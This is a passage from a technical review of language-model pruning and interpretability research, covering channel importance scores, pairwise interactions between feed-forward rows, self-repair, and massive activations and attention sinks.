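A forward pass computes h_i and a backward pass computes s_i for all channels at once. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 passages of 512 tokens, both passes together took about 15 minutes on one GPU, compared with eight minutes for recording activations alone.

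The scores are very uneven. In the median layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of channels (143 out of 14,336) account for 58.7% of the total score. Across layers, their share ranges from 33.0% to 86.1%. Cherilyn and Safaai call these channels supernodes. In OLMo-2-7B, the top 1%'s share grew from 18.6% early in pretraining to 71.7% at the end.

In the previous section, weight norms barely predicted LP, the estimate of damage. The near-zero rank correlations for the down column (−0.003) and the up row (−0.005) may partly reflect their arbitrary relative scale. Multiplying the up row by a positive constant and dividing the down column by the same constant changes both norms but not LP, because h_i is multiplied by that constant and s_i is divided by it. The product of the two norms doesn't change either, so it would be a fairer test of whether weight size predicts LP. The gate row can't be rescaled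 this way, which could explain why its norm is slightly informative.

Activation power, the average of h_i², is a better guide, but it omits the gradient. In a typical layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of channels by activation and the top 1% by LP share only about 15 of 143 channels. How much the gradient adds seems to depend on the model. Cherilyn and Safaai replaced LP with the product of the average squared activation and the average squared gradient, which ignores whether the two are large at the same tokens. With aggregation matched across model sizes, the top 1% then held 38.3% of the total in the 8B model, almost as much as the 40.2% for LP itself. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 32.1% and 61.4%, so much of the concentration there comes from large activations and large gradients occurring at the same tokens.

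### Deleting half the channels

Cherilyn and Safaai then deleted half of the feed-forward channels in Llama-3.1-8B without retraining, removing at most 70% of the channels in any one layer. To apply magnitude pruning and Wanda to channels, they added up the scores of all the weights in each channel. The loss increases below are converted from their perplexities.

| Score used to choose channels | Perplexity | Rise in loss | Supernodes deleted |
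|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 6.2 | – | – |
| Random choice | 17,428.5 | 435% | about 50% expected |
| Magnitude | 9,790.2 | 404% | 41.7% |
| Wanda, summed by channel | 989.2 | 278% | 24.3% |
| Activation size | 65.5 | 129% | 19.6% |
| LP | 55.8 | 120% | 0% |

Pruning by weight magnitude did little better than random pruning at sparing supernodes. It deleted 1,910 of the 4,576, while random pruning would delete about 2,288. The difference is too large to be luck, so channels with large weights are supernodes slightly more often than other channels, but this tendency is far too weak to protect the model.

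Most of the improvement comes from measuring activations. Ranking channels by activation size cut the rise in loss from 404% to 129%, and adding the gradient lowered it only slightly more, to 120%. Wanda did worse than activation size alone, perhaps because of how it was adapted to score whole channels. Every gate and up row in a layer receives the same input vector, so Wanda's scores for those weights, which make up two-thirds of the channel, can differ between channels only because the weights differ. Only the down-column scores depend on the channel's own activation. Wanda was originally designed to remove individual weights, and when used that way to delete half of the feed-forward weights, it raised perplexity only from 6.2 to 9.3.

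The gradient adds more in Llama-3.1-70B, which has an unpruned perplexity of 2.79:

| Score used to choose channels | Perplexity, 50% deleted | Perplexity, 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 123.48 | 14,061.21 |
| Activation size | 26.84 | 420.51 |
| Wanda, summed by channel | 15.43 | 349.04 |
| LP | 10.71 | 36.29 |

Magnitude is again the worst of these four by a wide margin. The order of Wanda and activation size is reversed, so neither is reliably better, and the explanation based on shared inputs can't be complete.

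Perplexity overstates how well the best pruned models perform. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the unpruned 8B model scored 69%. It scored 29% after pruning by LP and 30% after pruning by magnitude. At this level of pruning, the two methods differ in how well the model still predicts text, but neither preserves much of its performance on MMLU.

Perplexity can also rank two damaged models in a misleading order. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, deleted 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons by magnitude and tested which of two names the pruned model chose to complete a sentence. Researchers have identified 26 attention heads involved in this task. All 26 were intact, but the ones that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the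 time. Its perplexity was 74.6, much better than the 140.1 of a model with randomly removed attention heads.

### How critical are the supernodes?

LP is an estimate, so the 58.7% is a share of predicted damage, not measured damage. The prediction treats channels one at a time, assumes small changes and drops the first-order term. The share held by the top channels also depends on squaring. If one averages |h_i s_i| instead of its square, the top 1% of channels in Llama-3.1-8B hold 4.9% of the total, compared with 40.2% for LP under the same aggregation method. Squaring follows from the second-order formula, but it gives great weight to rare tokens with extreme values, where the small-change assumption is least likely to hold.

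The best evidence that the supernodes matter comes from deleting them deliberately. When Cherilyn and Safaai deleted half of the channels, including the supernodes, perplexity rose to 811,894, far higher than with random deletion. Replacing the supernodes' activations with their averages was also very damaging, whereas doing the same to random channels had almost no effect. Supernodes therefore do more than supply a constant, unlike the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B, which could be replaced with their averages without harming the model.

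This shows that the supernodes include channels the model needs, but many of them may be dispensable. Pruning by activation size deleted 897 supernodes, yet perplexity was 65.5, close to the 55.8 reached by deleting none. Another pruning method, RIA, deleted only 710, but perplexity was 109.7. Which supernodes a method deletes evidently matters more than how many. Those with large activations may be the important ones, since pruning by activation size tends to keep them, but nobody has tested them separately.

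Cherilyn and Safaai's pruning method explicitly protects the supernodes, but this is unnecessary at 50% pruning because the method deletes the channels with the lowest LP first and never deletes more than 70% of a layer. The top 1% by LP would therefore survive anyway. Protecting the same number of random channels instead gave a perplexity of 55.9 ± 0.5. In the 70B model, protecting the channels with the largest activations also gave the same perplexity, 10.71. The good results are therefore evidence that LP ranks channels well, not that explicitly protecting the supernodes preserves the model's performance.

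The advantage over Wanda is also uneven. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting half the channels by LP gave a perplexity of 15.43, while Wanda gave 15.20 and magnitude was again far behind at 134.08. If Wanda did badly in Llama-3.1-8B mainly because it failed to spare a small critical core, it should also have done badly in OLMo-2-7B, where LP is more concentrated. Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B fall between these two models. For these three, Wanda gave perplexities of 352.0, 62.0 and 89.1, and a close variant of the LP method gave 25.3, 19.5 and 21.2.

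Which channels are supernodes depends on the text used to find them. Across encyclopedia articles, web pages, computer code and scientific papers, two sets of supernodes overlap by about 6% on average (channels in both sets divided by channels in either). That is about 16 shared channels out of 143, where chance would give one or two, so a channel's LP depends partly on the model and partly on the sample. When channels are chosen by activation instead, the overlap is about 3.7 times as large.

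Cherilyn and Safaai's results don't support their recommendation to choose sample text that resembles what the model will read in use. With 128 passages of web text, a variant of their method reached a perplexity of 40.3 on WikiText-2, better than the 48.4 it reached with 128 passages from WikiText-2's own training set. If the two samples give largely different supernodes, as the average overlap suggests, most of the channels on either list can't be essential for predicting that text. The amount of sample text also matters. The same variant reached a perplexity of 79.3 with 32 passages and 55.7 with 64, so the gap between activation size and LP in the 8B model, 65.5 against 55.8, is no larger than a change in sample size can produce.

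### Weight times gradient

Gradients can also score single weights, and here researchers have removed the top of the ranking instead of the bottom. Datta and colleagues define the weight-adjusted gradient of a weight θ as

$$\text{WAG} = -\,\theta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}$$

where ℓ is the loss. Multiplying the weight by 1 + ε, for a small ε, changes the loss by about −ε · WAG, so the score measures sensitivity to relative changes in a weight. Like LP, it is immune to the arbitrary rescaling of up rows and down columns. The two are closely related, because adding up θ ∂ℓ/∂θ over column i of the down matrix gives h_i s_i at each token, the quantity that LP squares and averages.

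Datta and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on coding, mathematics and commonsense questions. They ranked all the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices together by absolute WAG, then masked up to two in every million. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on most of the tests fell to nearly zero after they masked about 1,500 weights. Masking the same number of weights by size alone or by gradient alone caused no consistent collapse. In one example, Qwen3-4B answered a word problem by repeating the name "Greg" after they masked the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute WAG. It still solved the problem when they instead masked the 8,000 with the largest values or the 8,000 with the steepest gradients.

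For these models, then, the largest weights are not the ones that matter most. The comparison favours WAG in one respect, though, because Datta and colleagues computed the gradients on each task's evaluation set. The score may therefore have used the same examples later used to measure the damage, whereas a ranking by size uses no examples. The weights WAG selects also differ from the known super weights in that most are in the final layers and it takes hundreds or thousands of them to break a model.

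WAG finds sensitive weights but does not predict the effect of removing them. Masking the weights with the most negative scores caused collapse, as did masking those with the most positive scores. Zeroing a weight corresponds to ε = −1, so the formula predicts a rise in loss equal to the weight's WAG, which means that removing a weight with a strongly negative score should improve the model. The approximation holds for small changes in a weight, and zeroing thousands of weights together is far outside that range. In the terms used for output rows, WAG gives strong enrichment but is so poorly calibrated that it can get the sign of the effect wrong.

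Quantization also tests the top of the ranking, because some methods keep the most important weights at high precision. Datta and colleagues divided each matrix into groups of weights, kept the top 5% or 10% of groups at 16 bits and reduced the rest to 4 bits. Averaged over two coding tests, Llama-3.2-3B solved 29.2% of problems when they chose the groups at random, 29.7% when they chose by weight size and 35.2% when they chose by WAG. In Gemma3-12B, the figures were 52.3%, 52.7% and 53.3%, too close to separate given the variation between runs. An older second-order score, Optimal Brain Surgeon, reached 34.8% in Llama-3.2-3B without using the gradient of the loss. It combines the weights with statistics of their inputs, as Wanda does, so in that model using input statistics helped nearly as much as using the gradient, while choosing by weight size alone was almost no better than choosing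 at random.

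## Removing several rows at once

Pruning rows by scoring each one separately works only if the effects of removing them roughly add up, and for high-gain rows they may not. Removing row 161 from layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B nearly quadruples the loss, but also removing row 749 from the same layer brings the loss almost back to normal.

Let d_A be the rise in loss from removing row A alone, d_B the rise from removing row B alone, and d_AB the rise from removing both. The interaction between the two rows is

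$$E_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$$

If the interaction is zero, testing the rows one at a time is enough to predict the effect of removing both. If it is positive, removing both does more damage than the separate tests predict, and the pair is super-additive. If it is negative, removing both does less damage than predicted, and the pair is sub-additive.

### Why the effects need not add up

Two rows of the same layer do not interact within that layer, because each computes its own output coordinate from the same hidden channels. Zeroing row A therefore leaves row B's output, y_B, unchanged, and zeroing both rows changes the layer's output by the sum of the two separate changes.

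The interaction arises in later layers, which are nonlinear. Normalization is one source, because it divides the residual stream by its overall size, so a huge value in one coordinate shrinks all the others. Suppose a stream has 2,048 coordinates, two with a value of 100 and the rest with a value of 1. Zeroing one of the large values makes the ordinary coordinates 35% larger after normalization. Zeroing both makes them 228% larger, about three times the sum of the two separate effects.

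The second-order estimate used earlier for a single row extends to pairs:

$$E_{AB} \approx \mathbb{E}[\,y_A\, y_B\, h_{AB}\,]$$

Here h_AB is the mixed second derivative of the loss with respect to y_A and y_B, which measures how a change in one coordinate alters the loss's sensitivity to the other. It depends on how later layers combine the two coordinates, so neither the size of the rows nor their separate effects determine it. By the formula, halving both rows should produce a quarter of the interaction that zeroing them does.

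The size of an interaction also depends on the measure of damage. If removing either of two rows alone raises the loss by 1 and removing both raises it by 2, there is no interaction in the loss. But perplexity rises by 172% for each row and by 639% for the pair, so the effects look strongly super-additive.

### Three rows in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B

The sweep of this layer had found two rows that ruin the model when removed alone, row 227 (+698.9%) and row 161 (+287.2%), and a nearly harmless row, 749 (+2.2%), with a higher activation ratio than row 161. Tzanakakis and colleagues then removed the three rows in pairs, using the same test data:

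| Rows removed | Sum of separate effects | Measured effect | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | +986.1% | +866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | +701.1% | +772.9% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | +289.4% | +2.1% | −287.3 |

The negative interaction between rows 227 and 161 may not mean much. Removing row 227 alone probably makes the model's predictions worse than random guessing, and when predictions are already that poor, there is no reason to expect removing another row to increase the loss proportionally.

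This explanation can't apply to rows 161 and 749, because removing both does far less damage than removing row 161 alone. Row 161 is therefore critical only while row 749 is present. Their effects wouldn't add up under any other measure that ranks the outcomes in the same order.

A programming error could produce the same numbers. If the code had restored row 161 before measuring the pair, the loss would have risen by 2.2%, the increase from removing row 749 alone, which is almost exactly the measured value. Tzanakakis and colleagues therefore repeated all six measurements with a separate program that kept its own copies of the rows and checked the intact model's loss after each restoration. Every value was the same, the order of removal made no difference, and the intact model's loss was identical to ten significant figures. This makes a restoration error very unlikely, although no other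 group has repeated the experiment.

They also compared the directions of the rows. The cosine of the angle between two rows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Across all 19,900 pairs of the layer's 200 highest-norm rows, the average cosine was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.022. Rows 161 and 749 had the highest cosine, 0.395, and rows 227 and 749 had the lowest, −0.398. The cosine for rows 227 and 161 was unremarkable, at −0.032.

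Tzanakakis and colleagues argue that the positive alignment of rows 161 and 749 rules out the simplest explanation, that the two rows cancel each other. This argument is weak because the rows write to different coordinates. Whether their outputs cancel depends on the later weights that combine them, which can easily subtract one from the other. The asymmetry of the damage is better evidence against mutual cancellation. If each row served to cancel the other, removing row 749 alone should also do serious damage.

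A one-sided version of cancellation would fit the numbers. Suppose that a later unit computes max(0, a − b), where a comes from row 749 and b from row 161, and that any output from this unit harms the predictions. If a and b are normally equal and positive, the unit outputs zero in the intact model. Removing row 161 makes it output a, which harms the predictions. Removing row 749 gives max(0, −b), which is zero, and removing both rows also gives zero. This example is invented, and nobody has looked for such a unit in SmolLM2-1.7B. Tzanakakis and colleagues propose no mechanism, since finding one would require following the activations through the later layers.

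Across the three pairs, the interaction is more negative when the cosine is higher. But three pairs would show a perfect ordering, in one direction or the other, a third of the time by chance. The six measurements did not include removing all three rows together, which would be a useful further test. If the rows interacted only in pairs, removing all three should raise the loss by about 653%, slightly less than removing row 227 alone.

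### Dividing the damage between two rows

Since the effects of removing rows 161 and 749 are not additive, there is no obvious way to divide the joint damage between them. Shapley values, a method from game theory, offer one way. A row's Shapley value is the average amount its removal adds to the damage, taken over every order in which the rows could be removed.

| Order of removal | Added by row 161 | Added by row 749 |
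|---|---|---|
| 161, then 749 | +287.2 | −285.1 |
| 749, then 161 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +143.6 | −141.5 |

For two rows, this is the same as giving each row its separate effect plus half the interaction:

$$\phi_A = d_A + \tfrac{1}{2}E_{AB}$$

The two values add up to 2.1, the measured effect of removing both rows, whereas the effects of removing each row alone add up to 289.4. The two values also show that row 749 is involved in a large effect, which is not apparent from the 2.2% effect of removing it alone.

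However, neither value describes the result of any removal. Removing row 161 adds either 287.2 points or almost nothing, never about 143.6. Removing row 749 improves the model only if row 161 is already gone, though its negative value suggests that removing it always helps. The values also can't show that the rows interact, because two independent rows with effects of +143.6% and −141.5% would have the same Shapley values.

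A row's Shapley value also depends on which other rows are in the calculation. Paired with row 227 instead of row 749, row 161 gets a value of about 227.5. Including all three rows would require the missing joint measurement. An exact calculation for n rows needs the loss for all 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten rows and too many to measure for a whole layer.

### Two nearly harmless rows in DNABERT-2

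DNABERT-2 has a pair of rows with the opposite behaviour. Removing row 264 of layer 9 raises the loss by 0.0218 in absolute terms, and removing row 294 of the same layer raises it by 0.0064. Removing both raises it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum. Removing the rows separately increases perplexity by about 2% and 0.6%, while removing both multiplies it by nearly eight.

Zeroing the rows gives an interaction of 2.0118, but halving them gives only 0.0528, a 38-fold difference. The second-order formula predicts a fourfold difference, so it evidently fails for changes this large. An experiment that only halved the rows would have greatly underestimated how much they matter together.

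Tzanakakis and colleagues then tested whether interactions matter more widely among ten high-gain rows of the model, drawn from several layers. They measured the loss for 118 combinations of two or more rows and tried to predict it with four models of increasing complexity:

- F0 adds up the measured effects of removing each row alone.
- F1 multiplies that sum by one fitted number, in case the effects add up but on the wrong scale.
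- F2 fits a separate contribution for each row, which need not equal the row's effect when removed alone.
- F3 also fits a term for each of the 45 pairs, which counts only when both rows of the pair are removed.

With a_i = 1 if row i is suppressed and 0 if it is not, the prediction of F3 is

$$\hat{d}(a) = \sum_i \beta_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, a_i a_j$$

and F2 is the same formula without the second sum. They fitted the coefficients on 78 combinations and used 20 others to choose how strongly to penalize large coefficients. The last 20 served only to test the predictions. The separate test matters because F3 has 55 coefficients and could fit 78 measurements closely without having found any real interactions.

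The measure of success was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. On the held-out combinations, going from F2 to F3 raised R² from 0.517 to 0.888 with halved rows and from 0.581 to 0.790 with zeroed rows. The average error fell by 54.7% and 24.4%. Dividing the same 118 combinations differently 100 times gave these median values of R²:

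| Model | Rows halved | Rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| F0: sum of single effects | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| F1: rescaled sum | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| F2: fitted row effects | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| F3: row effects and pairs | 0.92 | 0.76 |

F3 had a smaller average error than F2 in all 100 divisions at both strengths. The divisions reuse the same measurements, so they are not 100 independent tests, but they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of test set. Adding up single-row effects was less accurate than always predicting the average.

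The pair of rows 264 and 294 also had the largest of the 45 pair coefficients at both strengths. The 118 combinations did not include the direct test of removing only those two rows, so the fit and the direct test give the same result from different data. This is good evidence that the interaction is real and dominates this set of rows. Pair interactions do not fully explain the effects, though, because F3 predicts the effects of zeroing less well than those of halving. In Phi-3-mini, the same analysis of six rows did not explain the response to zeroing. Tzanakakis and colleagues did not fit any terms for three or more rows.

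### Measuring combinations instead of single parts

The sequence from F0 to F3 follows a procedure that Erramilli proposed in *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026). Tomography reconstructs something hidden from many partial measurements, as a medical scanner does from X-rays at different angles. Here the hidden quantities are the effects of a model's components, and each measurement changes several components at once:

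$$\tilde{y} = Ax + w$$

Each row of A records which components one intervention changed and by how much, x holds the unknown effects, ỹ holds the measured responses, and w is the part of those responses that the linear prediction doesn't explain. w depends on the intervention, unlike the noise in an ordinary measurement problem. The model's nonlinearity causes more error when the change is large, and the response to a very small change can be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

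If two components have an effect only in combination, no number of these basic measurements will reveal it, because x has no entry for the pair. To account for such effects, Erramilli adds a column to A for each product a_i a_j. With n components, this increases the number of unknowns from n to n + n(n − 1)/2, or from 64 to 2,080 when n is 64.

This doesn't have to take thousands of measurements if only a few of the unknowns are nonzero. In an artificial system with 64 components and four real effects, two of them interactions between pairs, Erramilli recovered the effects accurately from 64 to 72 combined measurements. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016. But he built the system to have no interactions among three or more components. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a row like 227 would dominate the response to any combination that included it. The DNABERT-2 pair also shows that real interactions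 can grow much faster than a product of two changes.

The procedure starts with the simplest predictive model and adds pair terms only if they improve predictions for new combinations, which they do not always do. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli pushed the activations along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to refuse a request. A predictive model without pair terms reached a held-out R² of 0.983, and adding all 28 pairs did not detectably reduce the average error. Researchers therefore have to measure interactions case by case, even in large models.

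### Backups and counterweights

Researchers have studied interactions for longer as self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another attention layer often compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the probability of the most likely next token. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would be an obvious explanation for the compensation.

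The repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but some of the damage remained.

The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small. In a typical test sentence, Alice and Bob visit a shop together, Alice hands a book to someone, and the model must supply that person's name, "Bob". Three attention heads copy the name to the output, and eight backup heads can do the same. Erramilli measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Removing the three main heads lowered this margin by 0.463, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops.

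Two further heads, the negative name movers, suppress names that earlier heads have begun to copy. Averaged over eight kinds of prompt, removing them raised the margin by 2.270. When the main heads were also removed, the margin ended up only 0.136 above normal, because there was little copying left to suppress. Accounting for this interaction reduced the average error in predictions for new combinations of heads from 0.386 to 0.259, while accounting for the interaction with the backup heads reduced it only to 0.377. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. Much of the apparent repair therefore comes from these heads suppressing less when there is less copying.

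Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this explanation to self-repair in general. They studied how four text models judge statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting these neurons, they adjusted the signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much another component r contributed to the right answer at each step, and found that the contribution was close to a straight line:

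$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If γ_r is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the main neurons in the intact model and its opposition shrinks as their signal weakens. A component that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 components downstream of the main neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the values in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence covers only two narrow tasks. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights were visibly related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

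They could also partly predict the strength of this coupling from the weights. The slope tended to be steeper when the direction in which a main neuron writes more closely matched the direction in which a later component reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This measure ignores size. It is also not specific to interactions, because it predicted the later component's effect in the intact model about equally well.

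Zeroing a row does not change the output of any other row in its layer, so row 749 outputs the same values whether or not row 161 is zeroed. Any compensation for a lost row in the SmolLM2-1.7B and DNABERT-2 pairs must therefore come from later layers or from a fixed redundancy between the two rows' outputs.

Self-repair also does not always occur. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to process whether something is alive, removed them and repeated the search on what remained. It found no compact backup in any of the four models, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

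### An interaction score without a cutoff

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) tried to find when interactions are small enough to ignore in single-component tests, using small transformers trained on an artificial task. A marker showed which of two formats a question was in, and the right answer depended on the format. In a conditional collapse, a damaged network treats every question as if it were in the same format.

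One network gave a result much like that of rows 161 and 749. Deleting one attention head's contribution made the network misread 93% of questions in the first format, but it still answered 96.3% of those in the second correctly. Also deleting part of the same layer's feed-forward output reversed the failure, so that the network answered 99.7% of questions in the first format correctly and misread 97.7% of those in the second.

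Khemais traces one source of interaction exactly. A feed-forward layer reads a stream that already includes the output of the attention layer before it, so removing a head also changes what the feed-forward layer computes. If η is the part of the stream that the head supplied, r the stream with the head intact, and g the normalization and feed-forward layer together, the change is

$$g(r - \eta) - g(r)$$

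A calculation that treats the components as independent omits this term. There is no such term for two output rows of the same feed-forward layer, but there is a similar one for rows in different layers, because removing the earlier row changes the input to the later one.

Khemais measured the interaction in 39 ablations as the largest difference between the output score that the independent calculation predicted and the one the edited network produced. The calculation predicted the network's answers correctly less often when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 ablations, the calculation was accurate whenever the interaction was below 6.78 and inaccurate whenever it was above 9.95, with no ablations in between. But when Khemais applied this rule unchanged to all 39 ablations, using new test inputs, it failed for nine of them, and seven fell between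 the two values, so he withdrew the rule but kept the correlation.

Like the activation ratio in the SmolLM2 layer, the score ranks cases roughly correctly but does not provide a dependable threshold. Computing it also requires running the joint ablation, so it can't replace that test.

### What one-at-a-time tests get wrong

Removing one component at a time can produce false negatives. The two DNABERT-2 rows look unimportant by this test, and a pruning method that relied on the test might delete both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of single units in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a useless unit. The difference appears only after one removes the components that the backup stands in for.

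Removing one row at a time can also produce a kind of false positive. Row 161 looks indispensable when it alone is removed, but the model works almost normally if row 749 is removed too. The single-row test correctly measures the effect of removing only row 161, but it does not show that the model depends on that row for anything it could not do otherwise. Replacing activations instead of deleting them doesn't avoid the problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect this method usually attributes to one component also includes its interactions with others. In the GPT-2 name task, this hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others.

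The detector was right to flag row 749, which has the second-highest activation ratio in the layer. Removing the row alone has an effect of only 2.2%, which made flagging it look like a serious error, but it is involved in one of the largest interactions measured between two rows. The ratio does not indicate which rows it interacts with, or whether removing them together adds damage or undoes it.

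Testing every pair of rows is rarely practical. A layer with 2,048 rows has 2,096,128 pairs, which would take about 24 days to test at one second each. The 131,072 rows of Llama-7B form about 8.6 billion pairs. A single layer of SmolLM2-1.7B has 1.4 billion combinations of three rows.

Magnitude can shorten the list of pairs to test, since the 20 rows with the highest ratios in a layer form only 190 pairs. All the strong row interactions described here came from small sets of high-gain rows, but Tzanakakis and colleagues tested only such sets, so how often ordinary rows interact is unknown. Testing 300 random pairs without finding a strong interaction would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of pairs interact strongly, which could still be about 20,000 pairs in a layer of 2,048 rows.

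Another option is to remove one suspected row and then test each of the others again, which takes about 2,000 measurements instead of two million. Starting from row 264 of DNABERT-2, this would find row 294. But removing row 264 alone raises the loss by only 0.0218, and an effect that small gives little reason to start there.

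## What a critical row does in the computation

Ablation can show that a model depends on a row without showing what the row contributes. The best-studied case is row 2533 in the second layer of Llama 2 7B, which contains a published super weight. At the first token, this row outputs a very large value that barely changes between texts.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at a given layer are massive. Sun, Chen and colleagues found these massive activations only at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Across 100 texts, the largest in magnitude averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averaged −1,277.5, with a standard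 deviation of 14.6.

From the next layer onwards, most attention goes to the tokens that carry these values. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and every earlier one. It converts the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from those tokens. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the weight in many heads regardless of its meaning.

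One explanation for sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute, so it puts them on a token that adds little. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. When they added a gate that could reduce each head's output depending on the current token, the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. This is good evidence that sinks let a head contribute little when it has no gate to reduce its output.

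### Why the first token?

In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself. Two accounts from 2026 explain how this leads to a massive activation.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that later tokens average information from many positions, which evens out their vectors. The first token's vector stays unaveraged and varies much more across random inputs. In the second layer of Llama-2-7B, this vector matches a few hidden channels, which the paper calls super neurons, whose gate and up rows are exceptionally long. At the first token, the gate of channel 7890 opens and its up projection is very large. Most of the channel's weights in the down matrix are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one that writes to coordinate 2533. After the next normalization, that coordinate is about 263 times the average size of the first token's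 coordinates.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes the same event by output row. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention layer multiplies its vector by one fixed matrix. This moves the vector towards the trigger direction of the high-norm row operators. That direction is nearly the same for all of them, so their coordinates spike together and in fixed proportions. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they can spike too. Normalization then makes the vectors of all these tokens almost identical, which gives them nearly constant keys. The tokens become sinks for heads whose queries lie close to those keys. Near the end of the model, another feed-forward layer removes the spike by adding the opposite value.

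The two accounts agree on the token, the layer and the coordinate. Both are consistent with the search by Yu and colleagues, which found Llama-2-7B's super weight where row 2533 meets channel 7890. The accounts differ on whether the first token's vector is special because of its high variance or its fixed direction.

When Li and colleagues stopped the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a new sink, as expected under both accounts. It also became a sink when they exaggerated how far its attention output differed from the average output, but not when they multiplied the output by the same factor. This fits their emphasis on variance. But exaggerating the difference, unlike multiplying the output, also changes the output's direction, so the experiment doesn't rule out the other account.

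### Are the large weights a cause?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that high operator norms coincide with massive activations, and Li and colleagues showed that channels with long gate and up rows respond to the first token. Both findings are correlations, because neither study changed the size of the large weights to see what would happen. The length of an up row, unlike the operator norm, depends on the channel's arbitrary scaling.

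Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B removed most of the massive activation, which is still the best causal evidence. Reducing that weight in steps and measuring the activation each time would better test whether its size matters.

Models can also develop outliers without large gated weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced the gated feed-forward layers with single linear layers in one model and with extra attention layers in another. The largest activations in these models still reached 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, but they built up gradually over many layers. A high-gain row is evidently an efficient way to produce a massive activation.

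### Larger spikes, fewer sinks

The same training experiments show how loosely the size of a massive activation is tied to its function:

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
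| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Trained only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The models with the largest activations have the fewest sinks, and two models with very small activations predict text as well as the standard one. Massive activations are therefore not needed for good predictions or attention sinks. This limits the claim by Li and colleagues that the distorted first token makes sinks necessary, although the distortion may still explain how sinks form in standard models. A trained model can depend completely on a high-gain row that a model with a slightly different design would not develop.

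A spike's exact size can matter little because of normalization. Suppose the first token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Normalization rescales the vector to a length of 64, which leaves the large coordinate at 63.9 and the others at 0.06. A spike of 2,000 would become 64.0 and a spike of 500 would become 63.5, so later layers would receive almost the same input in all three cases. But if the spike disappeared, every other coordinate would be about 16 times larger after normalization.

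This could be one reason a row's activation ratio is such a poor predictor of the damage from removing it. It can't be the whole explanation, because Tzanakakis and colleagues found that merely halving the candidate row raised the loss by more than 300% in some models.

### One row at one position in GENERator

Tzanakakis and colleagues directly tested where a critical row has its effect, using row 2371 in layer 4 of GENERator-EUK-3B, the candidate for that model in their census. The row has a spectral concentration of 0.969, and its output is largest at the first position. That position also receives 37.9% of the attention, 33 times an even share.

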